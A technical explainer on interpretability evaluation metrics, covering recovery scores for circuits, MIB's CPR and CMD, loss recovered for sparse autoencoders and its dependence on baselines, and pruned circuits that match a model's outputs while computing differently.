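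In both tests, a score of 0% corresponded to the intact model's output on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference was 1.69 on the clean prompt and −0.57 for the circuit under zero ablation. Together with the score, these values imply a logit difference of about 0.02 on the corrupted prompt. The intact model therefore gave the two names nearly equal probability on the corrupted prompt, while zero ablation made the wrong name about 1.8 times as probable as the right one.

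Seth and colleagues describe the negative score as an inversion of the model's behaviour, not a measurement error. That is correct for the model with 30% of its neurons set to zero, but it doesn't show that these neurons favour the wrong name in the intact model, and the 0.893 suggests they don't. Zeroing every neuron and using the result as the lower reference would show how much of the negative score comes from mixing two ablations.

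The score also depends on which neurons are chosen. When Seth and colleagues chose them with a method that averages gradients over several points, a circuit of the same size scored 0.241 under zero ablation. They attribute the difference to noise in gradients taken at a single point, which they expect to be worst for small units such as neurons. Their other results are consistent with this. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, the two methods gave much closer scores, 0.215 and 0.346.

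### Clipping, signed scores and distances

Researchers can report these values as they are, clip them to the range from 0% to 100%, or report how far they are from 100%. The last column of this table uses the bounded score from *Query Circuits*, which is 100% minus the value's distance from 100%, with negative results set to zero.

| Signed score | Clipped score | Distance from 100%, in points | Bounded distance score |
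|---|---|---|---|
| 348% | 100% | 248 | 0% |
| 125% | 100% | 25 | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 25 | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 20% |
| −35% | 0% | 135 | 0% |

Clipping is the most misleading option if the aim is to match the model. It would turn Hanna and Mueller's 348% into a perfect score, and would make the inversion that Seth and colleagues found look the same as a circuit with no effect. It also changes averages when researchers clip each prompt's score before averaging. For example, clipping lowers the average of 150% and 50% from 100% to 75%, and raises the average of −50% and 50% from zero to 25%.

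Signed scores preserve the direction of the error, which helps in finding its cause. For example, a score of 125% may result from a missing suppressor, and 75% from a missing promoter. But when signed scores are averaged, an overshoot on one prompt can cancel a shortfall on another. Averaging the absolute distance from 100% prevents this, but it treats 125% and 75% as equally good.

Seth and colleagues report signed scores by default and make clipping optional. Their software instead marks a score as invalid if the two references are almost equal or in the wrong order.

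### CPR and CMD

A method that ranks components can produce circuits of many sizes, and some may overshoot while others fall short. *MIB* summarizes the whole curve of scores with two numbers. If f(k) is the score, written as a fraction, of a circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best.

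In practice, *MIB* scores circuits at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. It estimates each area with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends. The following example uses fewer sizes.

| Share of connections kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

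Method A's CPR is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.81. Method B's CPR is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.45 + 0.5 × 1.2, or about 1.19, so method B is better by CPR.

For CMD, the same rule applies to the distances from 1. Method A's distances are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give a CMD of 0.19. Method B's are 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, which give about 0.39, so Method A is better by CMD.

The two summaries can disagree only because of overshoot. If a curve never rises above 1, CMD is simply 1 − CPR, so both give the same ranking. In general,

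CMD = 1 − CPR + 2 × (area of the curve above 1)

*MIB* introduced the two measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR suits a search for components that help the model do a task, while CMD suits an attempt to explain everything that affects the model's behaviour on it, including suppressors. CMD is the relevant measure for a claim that a circuit reproduces the model, because a circuit with a high CPR may behave quite differently from the model. Neither measure has a fixed best and worst value in practice. For scale, circuits built from random rankings had a CMD of 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, and the best method had 0.02.

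Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on twelve combinations of model and task from *MIB*, and CPR and CMD gave very different results. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. But its average CMD, calculated from the totals they report, was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included almost the whole model would have a CMD close to 1. However, CMD has no upper limit, so a few very large overshoots could account for much of the 0.92.

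Both measures also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections make up half of the total width, while those with less than 1% make up only a hundredth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose a third summary, the circuit recognition score, which averages over the logarithm of circuit size and counts any score above 1 as 1.

Two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B illustrate the difference. The early curve recovers much of the behaviour with very small circuits, while the late curve stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components and then overshoots 100%. The late curve is better by CPR (1.01 compared with 0.94) and slightly better by 1 − CMD (0.95 compared with 0.94), but the early curve is better by the circuit recognition score (0.76 compared with 0.59). The circuit recognition score favours methods that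 find small circuits, but because it clips at 1, a circuit at 150% scores the same as one that matches the model exactly.

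## Loss recovered and sparse autoencoders

Researchers test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by feeding its imperfect copy of an activation back into the model and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. They usually report the result as loss recovered.

### Swapping in a reconstruction

An SAE takes an activation x, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, from one site in the model, such as the output of an MLP or the residual stream after a given layer. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, f(x), and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

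f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W terms are matrices, the b terms are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction one feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. In the standard design, training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero. The average number of active features per token is called L0. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a single concept, which individual neurons rarely do.

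To find out what the reconstruction has lost, a researcher runs the language model on ordinary text up to the chosen site, replaces x with x̂ at every token, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The prediction loss of this run is L_SAE. With L_model for the intact model and L_zero for a run in which zeros replace x,

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Loss recovered uses the usual recovery formula, with zero ablation as the lower reference. It works on any text because, unlike a score based on the logit difference, it doesn't require pairs of prompts or a chosen wrong answer.

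### From causal scrubbing to SAE benchmarks

The term was already in use in 2022 with a different lower reference. *Causal scrubbing* sets 0% at the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the examples, so the model's confident predictions are scored against unrelated answers. This loss is higher than the loss from a sensible guess made with no information. Suppose a model answers balanced yes-or-no questions correctly with 99% confidence, for a loss of 0.01 nats. With shuffled answers, its loss is about 2.31. Always answering "50% yes" gives a loss of 0.69 and therefore scores (2.31 − 0.69)/(2.31 − 0.01), or 70%, even though the answer doesn't depend on the question. The method's developers call the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and use it only to compare the sizes of losses.

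A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, uses another lower reference. Induction heads continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. On tokens where this helps, a small two-layer model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the researchers gave its induction heads activations from other text. They measured recovery as a fraction of this 0.053 increase. The standard account of how induction heads work recovered 35% of it, and more detailed accounts recovered between 62% and 91%.

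The test was demanding because the losses that defined 0% and 100% were close together. A score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If 0% had instead been set at a loss of 5 nats, the same flawed account would have scored 99.3%.

SAE researchers adopted zero ablation as the baseline. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Their main SAE, with 4,096 features, recovered 79% of the loss, so using its reconstruction raised the loss by 21% as much as removing the MLP did. An SAE with 131,072 features and a different sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

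Bricken and colleagues warned that the fraction of loss recovered may be misleading, because they expected each further gain to require more features than the last. They also doubted that every feature had a single clear meaning. But they thought the 79% measured something real, because switching individual features on and off changed the model's predictions in ways that matched their interpretations of the features.

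*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, uses the same zero-ablation formula under the name "cross entropy loss score".

### How the lower reference sets the score

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats and an SAE raises it to 3. This table gives the SAE's score with four lower references. The losses are illustrative, except for the uniform guess's loss, which follows from the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

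| What counts as 0% | Loss at 0% | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in place of the activation | 13 | 91% |
| Equal probability for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary | 10.8 | 89% |
| The average activation | 7 | 80% |
| Twice the intact model's loss | 4 | 50% |

In every row, the SAE lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 5%, using geometric means because they correspond to average loss. A separate, much smaller language model with a loss of 3 would also score 91% on the first row's scale, although it explains nothing about how the larger model works.

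*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, uses the definition in the last row, where 0% means that the loss has doubled. It warns against comparing its values with those in other papers without converting them first.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), used the zero-ablation score but listed its defects in an appendix. They consider zeros too poor a baseline and prefer the average activation. An SAE with almost no active features outputs little more than the constant b_dec. If b_dec is close to the average activation, the SAE in the example has a loss of about 7 and scores (13 − 7)/(13 − 2), or about 55%, even though its output carries almost no information about the text. It would score about 0% if the average activation were the baseline.

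Their paper introduced the Gated SAE, which separates deciding which features are active from estimating how strongly they are active. It needed about half as many active features as a standard SAE to reach a similar loss recovered. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) cite the paper as an example of the zero-ablation practice and argue that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score.

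Rajamanoharan and colleagues reply that the choice of lower reference doesn't affect a comparison of methods at one site. Changing the reference changes only the gap, which multiplies every score's shortfall from 100% by the same number. In the example, going from zeros to the average multiplies each shortfall by 11/5, or 2.2, so a shortfall of 9.1% becomes 20%. The order of the SAEs stays the same, and a plot of the scores would differ only in its axis labels.

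This is correct, so the finding that Gated SAEs beat standard ones still holds. But a reader could still be misled into thinking that a score of 98% means little is missing. The relabelling also hides how large the differences are, since an SAE at 99% increases the loss half as much as one at 98%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses with and without zero ablation so that others could convert the scores, and their next paper used the increase in loss itself.

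### Why scores from different sites can't be compared

The defence works only within a single site because the gap varies greatly between sites. Setting the residual stream to zero at every position gives the later layers the same input whatever the text was, so the model's predictions can't depend on the text. Zeroing one MLP or one layer's attention output leaves the rest of the stream in place, and the other layers can often still function without that contribution.

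Rajamanoharan and colleagues report zero-ablation losses for Gemma-7B that vary widely between sites. The model's intact loss is 2.543. Each cell below gives the increase in loss from zeroing the site, then the score of a hypothetical SAE that raises the loss by 0.01 nats at that site.

| Layer | MLP output | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.234 (95.7%) | 0.187 (94.6%) | 13.6 (99.93%) |
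| 13 | 0.045 (77.9%) | 0.014 (28.6%) | 27.8 (99.96%) |
| 20 | 0.146 (93.1%) | 0.030 (66.7%) | 17.0 (99.94%) |
| 27 | 23.6 (99.96%) | 0.539 (98.1%) | 9.9 (99.90%) |

At layer 13, the same small error gives a loss recovered of 28.6% at the attention output and 99.96% in the residual stream. Zeroing a single component usually raises the loss less than zeroing the residual stream, but at the last layer, zeroing the MLP raises it more.

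Zero-ablating the residual stream can also produce a higher loss than uniform guessing. Layer 27 is Gemma-7B's last, and a zero vector there gives every token the same logit. The loss after ablation is therefore 12.4534, the natural logarithm of the model's vocabulary size, 256,128. At layer 13 the loss is 30.36, because the later layers turn the zero vector into confident wrong predictions. A replacement that made the model give all tokens equal probability would therefore score 64% at layer 13 and 0% at layer 27.

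A smaller gap between the zero-ablated and intact losses can also reverse a comparison. *sparse mlp distillation*, a post on replacing a four-layer model's MLPs with sparser ones, reports an intact loss of 1.13 nats. The first-layer replacement raised the loss by 0.11 nats, for a loss recovered of 96%. The third-layer replacement raised it by only 0.08 nats but scored 81%, because zeroing the original MLP raised the loss by 0.43 nats there and by 2.59 in the first layer. For comparisons within one model, the increase in loss avoids this problem.

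### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

Loss recovered compares the model's predictions with the text, so an SAE can score above 100% by making them fit the text better. If p is the true distribution of the next token, m the intact model's prediction and q the prediction with the SAE in place, then on average

L_SAE − L_model = KL(p, q) − KL(p, m)

When the model predicts the text as well as possible, m equals p and the last term is zero. Any change to the predictions then raises the loss by KL(m, q), the divergence of the altered predictions from the original ones. When the model fits the text less well, a reconstruction error can happen to correct its predictions.

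Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed this at the attention output of Gemma-7B's last layer, where the score exceeded 100%. The text they used for the SAEs differed from the text Gemma was trained on, and replacing that output with its mean lowered the loss. Using the mean as the lower reference would not have fixed the score, because 0% would then have corresponded to a lower loss than 100%.

Harmful and helpful changes can also cancel across tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore measured both the increase in loss and the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions.

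### Training compute as a yardstick

It is hard to tell whether an increase in loss is large, even when it is reported in nats. Language models improve slowly with scale, so 0.1 nats can be the difference between a strong model and one trained with a fraction of the resources. Gao and colleagues propose expressing the increase in terms of training compute, as the fraction of the original model's compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the one containing the SAE.

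The conversion relies on a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as training compute C increases. A common form is

L = E + k · C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and k and α are constants fitted to a family of models. The part above E is the reducible loss. If an SAE multiplies the reducible loss by r, the equivalent share of compute is r^(−1/α).

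Suppose α is 0.05 and an SAE raises the reducible loss from 1.0 to 1.1. The equivalent compute is 1.1^(−20), or about 15% of the original. If zero ablation adds 10 nats, the same SAE has recovered 99% of the loss. In the earlier example, where the loss rose from 2 to 3 and the SAE recovered 91%, the equivalent compute would be 1.5^(−20), or 0.03% of the original, even if all of the loss were reducible.

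Gao and colleagues applied the measure to an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation formula. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures describe the same run. The 98.2% shows that the reconstruction is far better than an empty residual stream. The 10% shows that using the reconstruction erased much of the improvement in loss from the last tenfold increase in compute. The 10% figure is more informative about how much of GPT-4's ability the features account for.

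It is also harder to calculate, because the researcher needs the losses of smaller models trained in the same way on the same kind of data. Gao and colleagues had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but most outsiders don't have such a series for the models they study. In online discussion of the Gated SAE paper, one objection was that training these extra models takes more compute. The reply was that they need little compared with the large model and that many model families already include them.

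The result is also sensitive to the fitted constants. For a 10% rise in reducible loss, the equivalent compute is 15% of the original if α is 0.05, 26% if it is 0.07 and 39% if it is 0.1. An error in E has a similar effect because it changes r.

Equivalent compute also does not make sites comparable. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the attention output of layer 13 raises the loss by only 0.014 nats. With a reducible loss of 1 and α of 0.05, the equivalent compute is 76%, so an SAE that outputs only zeros would seem to preserve most of the model. A researcher could rescale the compute figure so that the ablated model scores zero, but the score would then depend on the choice of ablation again.

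A damaged large model and an intact small one with the same average loss may also fail on different text. The figure matches models only by average loss, so it doesn't show which abilities the damaged model kept.

### Errors in directions the model uses

SAE training minimizes the distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, but errors of the same size can degrade the model's predictions by different amounts. Gurnee (2024), as reviewed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), compared each SAE reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, measured by KL divergence, and increased the loss two to four times as much. The difference was smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs,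 and in some layers it disappeared.

One likely reason is that a random error spreads equally over all directions. If later layers respond strongly to only a tenth of the dimensions, about a tenth of a random error's squared length falls in those dimensions. An SAE's error is whatever its features don't capture, which probably includes information that the model uses.

Like recovery scores, however, this comparison depends on its baseline. Two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the effect vanishes when a different kind of perturbation replaces the random one. Gurnee's result therefore shows that SAE errors do more harm than errors in arbitrary directions, but not that they are unusually harmful compared with every reasonable alternative.

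Other evidence suggests that the errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. If the errors concentrate on particular kinds of text, the average loss can look good even though the features miss most of what the model does on that text.

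Gao and colleagues found that the type of SAE also matters. Their TopK design keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. At the same squared error in GPT-2 small, it raised the loss less than other designs did. Loss recovered therefore provides information that squared error doesn't, because it depends on where the errors fall.

### Whether high scores go with correct features

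Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could score perfectly by assigning a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation exactly with one active feature, so loss recovered would be 100% and L0 would be 1, but the features would have no useful structure. Researchers therefore compare SAEs of limited size, usually by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. In doing so, they assume that better reconstruction at the same L0 means better features.

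Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a case where this assumption fails. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. They then limited L0 to 5 and compared a trained SAE with one they built from the true features. The trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct one (4.88).

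The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together. Suppose features A and B are at right angles and have length 1, B is active half the time A is, and the SAE can use only one feature. A pure A feature leaves a squared error of 1 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, for an average of 0.5. A feature made of A plus half of B leaves a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. The mixture halves the average error but no longer represents one concept.

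Someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, so the problem may be common. Their artificial activations have no prediction loss because they don't come from a language model, so the experiment is relevant to loss recovered only to the extent that loss tracks squared error. Gao and colleagues found that the two track each other closely when L0 is fixed and only the size of the SAE varies.

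Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder version with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. They set the SAEs' size and L0 to the true values, and made some features much more common than others, as researchers find in real models. All four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Explained variance is a recovery score based on squared error, where a perfect copy of the activations scores 100% and the average activation scores 0%. But three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK found 43%.

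When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of for each token, found only 3, but its explained variance was about 0.67, close to its value in the harder setting.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained with some parts frozen at random values. In the "frozen decoder" version, every feature's direction is random. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

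With about 160 active features, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen version and 0.58 for the frozen-decoder version. The soft-frozen SAEs also matched or came close to ordinary ones on tests of whether a language model could describe the features and whether editing them changed specific facts.

Their conclusion that current measures can't show that features are meaningful is sound, but the evidence about reconstruction is mixed. The soft-frozen result is less surprising than it seems, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned. Explained variance was much lower with fully random directions, so reconstruction did distinguish them from learned ones. A test that picked the single best feature for recognizing a concept failed to do so, at least for BatchTopK with an L0 of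 225, where the frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70.

SAEs with equally good reconstructions can also learn different features. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs trained from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but at that point the features of different SAEs were no more similar than random directions. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, so stopping when the reconstruction loss levelled off would give features that depended largely on the starting point.

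In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published the most direct comparison of loss recovered with other measures. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested groups of features from general to specific, did best on four of the eight measures and close to best on a fifth. These measures included how cleanly the features separate related facts and whether specific features absorb more general ones. But Matryoshka SAEs had slightly lower loss recovered than other designs with the same L0. Five designs developed mainly to improve reconstruction often scored similarly on the other measures.

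The benchmark also includes a control inspired by *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs scored much lower than those for the trained model on all but one measure. The exception measures changes in the accuracy of classifiers that detect concepts from the activations, and those classifiers were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

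## When a high-scoring circuit computes something different

A recovery score compares only the outputs of a circuit and the full model, and only on a chosen set of prompts. A circuit that scores 100% may therefore follow a different rule that happens to agree with the model's on those prompts. Even a circuit that agrees with the model on every possible input may reach the answer in a different way.

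*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks small enough to check completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the researchers could list the network's circuits and test each one on all of them. Many different circuits matched the network perfectly. Even a single circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in several consistent ways. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and it's impossible to tell from the outputs which method a network uses.

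Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any of the perfect XOR circuits, but one who wants to know how the network computes the answer could not. For language models, even predictions may fail on new prompts, because the tested prompts are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

### Contributions that cancel

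Suppose four components contribute +3, +2, −2 and +1 to a logit difference, and ablating a component removes its contribution. The full model's logit difference is 4. A circuit that keeps only the +3 and +1 components also has a logit difference of 4, so with a lower reference of 0 it scores 100%, even though it omits two active components. Omitting only the −2 component would raise the logit difference to 6 and the score to 150%, but omitting the +2 component as well cancels that error.

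This matters if the two contributions cancel only on some prompts. Suppose the +2 component contributes 0.5 on another prompt and the others contribute the same as before. The full model's logit difference is now 2.5, while the circuit's is still 4, so the score is 160%. If the two always cancel, the circuit is a fair simplification for this output.

Niels and Iván, in a LessWrong post, describe a case where two nodes always cancel each other. Node A does the task by itself, and the other two nodes always output −1 and +1. Removing either one alone ruins the output, so each looks essential when a researcher tests nodes one at a time, but removing both changes nothing. A alone and all three nodes together each count as faithful, complete and minimal under the definitions that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit.

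Automatic searches make cancellation a bigger concern because they try many combinations. Suppose a model has 40 components, of which 22 contribute +1 and 18 contribute −1, so the total is again 4. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible circuits, about 113 billion, or one in ten, score exactly 100%. The smallest of these are 7,315 circuits with only four components each. A search for the smallest circuit with a perfect score would return one of them, leaving out 36 active components. Testing on more prompts rules out some of these circuits, but prompts from the same template may rule out few, because the components are likely to contribute in similar proportions across those prompts.

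### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers tried to make circuits easier to understand by forcing most of the weights to zero while training transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They then pruned the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. The pruning algorithm gives each node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It adjusts the switches to reduce both the prediction loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to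 a typical probability of 86% for the right token. Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary, dense models with a similar overall loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Drori (2026), in the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. In the main pronoun task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". A simplified version of IOI used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". In the remaining task, the model chose between a question mark and a full stop.

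The original result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the punctuation task. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori compared them with the intact models and found that several worked differently.

### What the pruned circuits did differently

Drori first changed the pronoun task so that the "right" continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a typical probability above 95% for the nonsense word, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. Training on ordinary stories gives no reason to expect a model to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from nodes that normally do other things.

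One circuit for the real pronoun task lacks an attention pattern that the model uses. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing the current token's query vector with the earlier token's key vector, then takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. In the intact model, one head gives most of its weight to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes, so there the head weights all tokens equally. It still passes on the name's gender because the circuit's only value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere.

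Drori says the original model could not use this shortcut, presumably because the head's other value nodes would have mixed in information from the rest of the sentence. Anyone who studied only the circuit would miss how the model locates the name.

Ablating some nodes can also change the roles of the remaining nodes, because it changes their inputs. In one IOI circuit, a node's activation at the last token depended on the gender of the first name, and the node raised or lowered the logit of "him" accordingly. In the intact model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name, so it couldn't have had that role. Similarly, one node separated questions from statements in a punctuation circuit but not in the intact model.

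Another of Drori's examples is less convincing. An early node was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the intact model. In both, the node seems to be higher for male names than for female names, so later nodes that respond to this difference could use it the same way.

The clearest failure occurred on prompts that the pruning algorithm hadn't seen. In the IOI prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names are male, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first-name rule gives "him", which is right, and the second-name rule gives "her".

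Counting only "him" and "her", the intact model gave the right pronoun a probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second-name rule would.

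All 100 runs used the same settings, which Drori had tuned for that model and task. Those settings could have happened to push many runs towards the wrong rule, so the proportion that failed may not be typical.

### The part played by final normalization

The rescaling step before the logits, which can cause overshoot, also helps explain how such small circuits can reach such a low loss. Suppose 20 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and a circuit keeps only two of them. If pruning also shrinks the rest of the residual stream to a tenth of its length, rescaling restores the right answer's original advantage, even though 18 of the nodes that produced it are gone.

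Drori found that the final residual stream was smaller in pruned models. When Drori froze each rescaling factor at its value in the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But freezing didn't reliably produce circuits that followed the right rule. On same-gender prompts, it improved circuits from a model with a 3,072-dimensional residual stream but worsened those from a model with 1,024 dimensions. Normalization therefore accounts for some of the circuits' small size, but there are other causes of unfaithfulness.

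The original method includes another adjustment that could have a similar effect. After pruning, the OpenAI researchers fit a scale and a shift to the final logits because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. Multiplying a logit difference of 0.4 by 10, for example, turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 55 to 1. The researchers say it is unclear whether the adjustment is principled.

### From task loss to recovery scores

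Drori selected circuits by task loss instead of a recovery score. But the score's two reference values are fixed for a given model, set of prompts and ablation, so requiring the loss to be below some value is the same as requiring the percentage of loss recovered to be above some value.

The IOI circuits would also have scored well on a probability scale. A loss below 0.15 nats implies an average probability of at least 86% for the right pronoun. If 0% means a probability of 50% (no preference between the pronouns) and 100% means the intact model's 89%, all 77 circuits would score at least 92% on opposite-gender prompts. On same-gender prompts, where the intact model's probability was 81%, a circuit with a probability near zero would score about −160%.

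Comparing the nonsense circuit with the intact model would have exposed it, since the model doesn't predict the nonsense words. The experiment shows that a search can combine a model's parts into a circuit that does something the model doesn't, if the search isn't required to match the model. The same-gender failures are more relevant to recovery scores, because those circuits did match the model closely on the prompts used to find them.

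### A similar result in a dense model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found the same problem in a dense model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents, then looked for the ones that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The intact model gave "her" a probability of 0.586, but with only six subcomponents left on, the probability rose to 0.895.

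The six form two easily understood pathways. One gives the next token the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

But if the omitted subcomponents were irrelevant, leaving some of them on shouldn't matter either. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to find the combination of omitted subcomponents that did the most damage when left on. With that combination on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They conclude that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. A set of 150 subcomponents, chosen partly to withstand this kind of test, kept the probability at 0.443.

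A worst-case test can be too harsh. A commenter on Drori's post who uses such tests warns that an unrestricted optimizer can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. But another experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues supports their conclusion without a worst-case test. The model had to close an angle bracket, and ablating the relevant subcomponents of one layer's attention output in the intact model lowered the probability of the right token from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers ablated those subcomponents in a pruned circuit with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed near 1, so the circuit didn't need subcomponents that the model relied on for this prediction.

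### How far the criticism reaches

The nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. A small circuit is better evidence than a large one because there are fewer small circuits to search. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are about 3 × 10³³ sets of 10 nodes and 4 × 10⁸⁷ sets of 30. But a small circuit can still be misleading, because preferring the smallest circuit also favors shortcuts such as the missing attention pattern.

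Drori also says that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports that distinction. It examined two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one from Drori's work, and two dense models, Pythia-70M and another from Drori's work. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models were individually interpretable, which was not true of the dense models.

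The type of ablation may have contributed to the failures. Drori set pruned nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Another commenter, apparently from the OpenAI team, had generally found smaller circuits with averages than with zeros.

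The OpenAI study also supports some of its circuits with stronger evidence than a low loss. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. If the intact model does the same, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The researchers confirmed this in the unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence that the circuit captures something the model does. The researchers still acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the causal scrubbing standard, which requires that any node outside the circuit can take any of its usual values without affecting the result.

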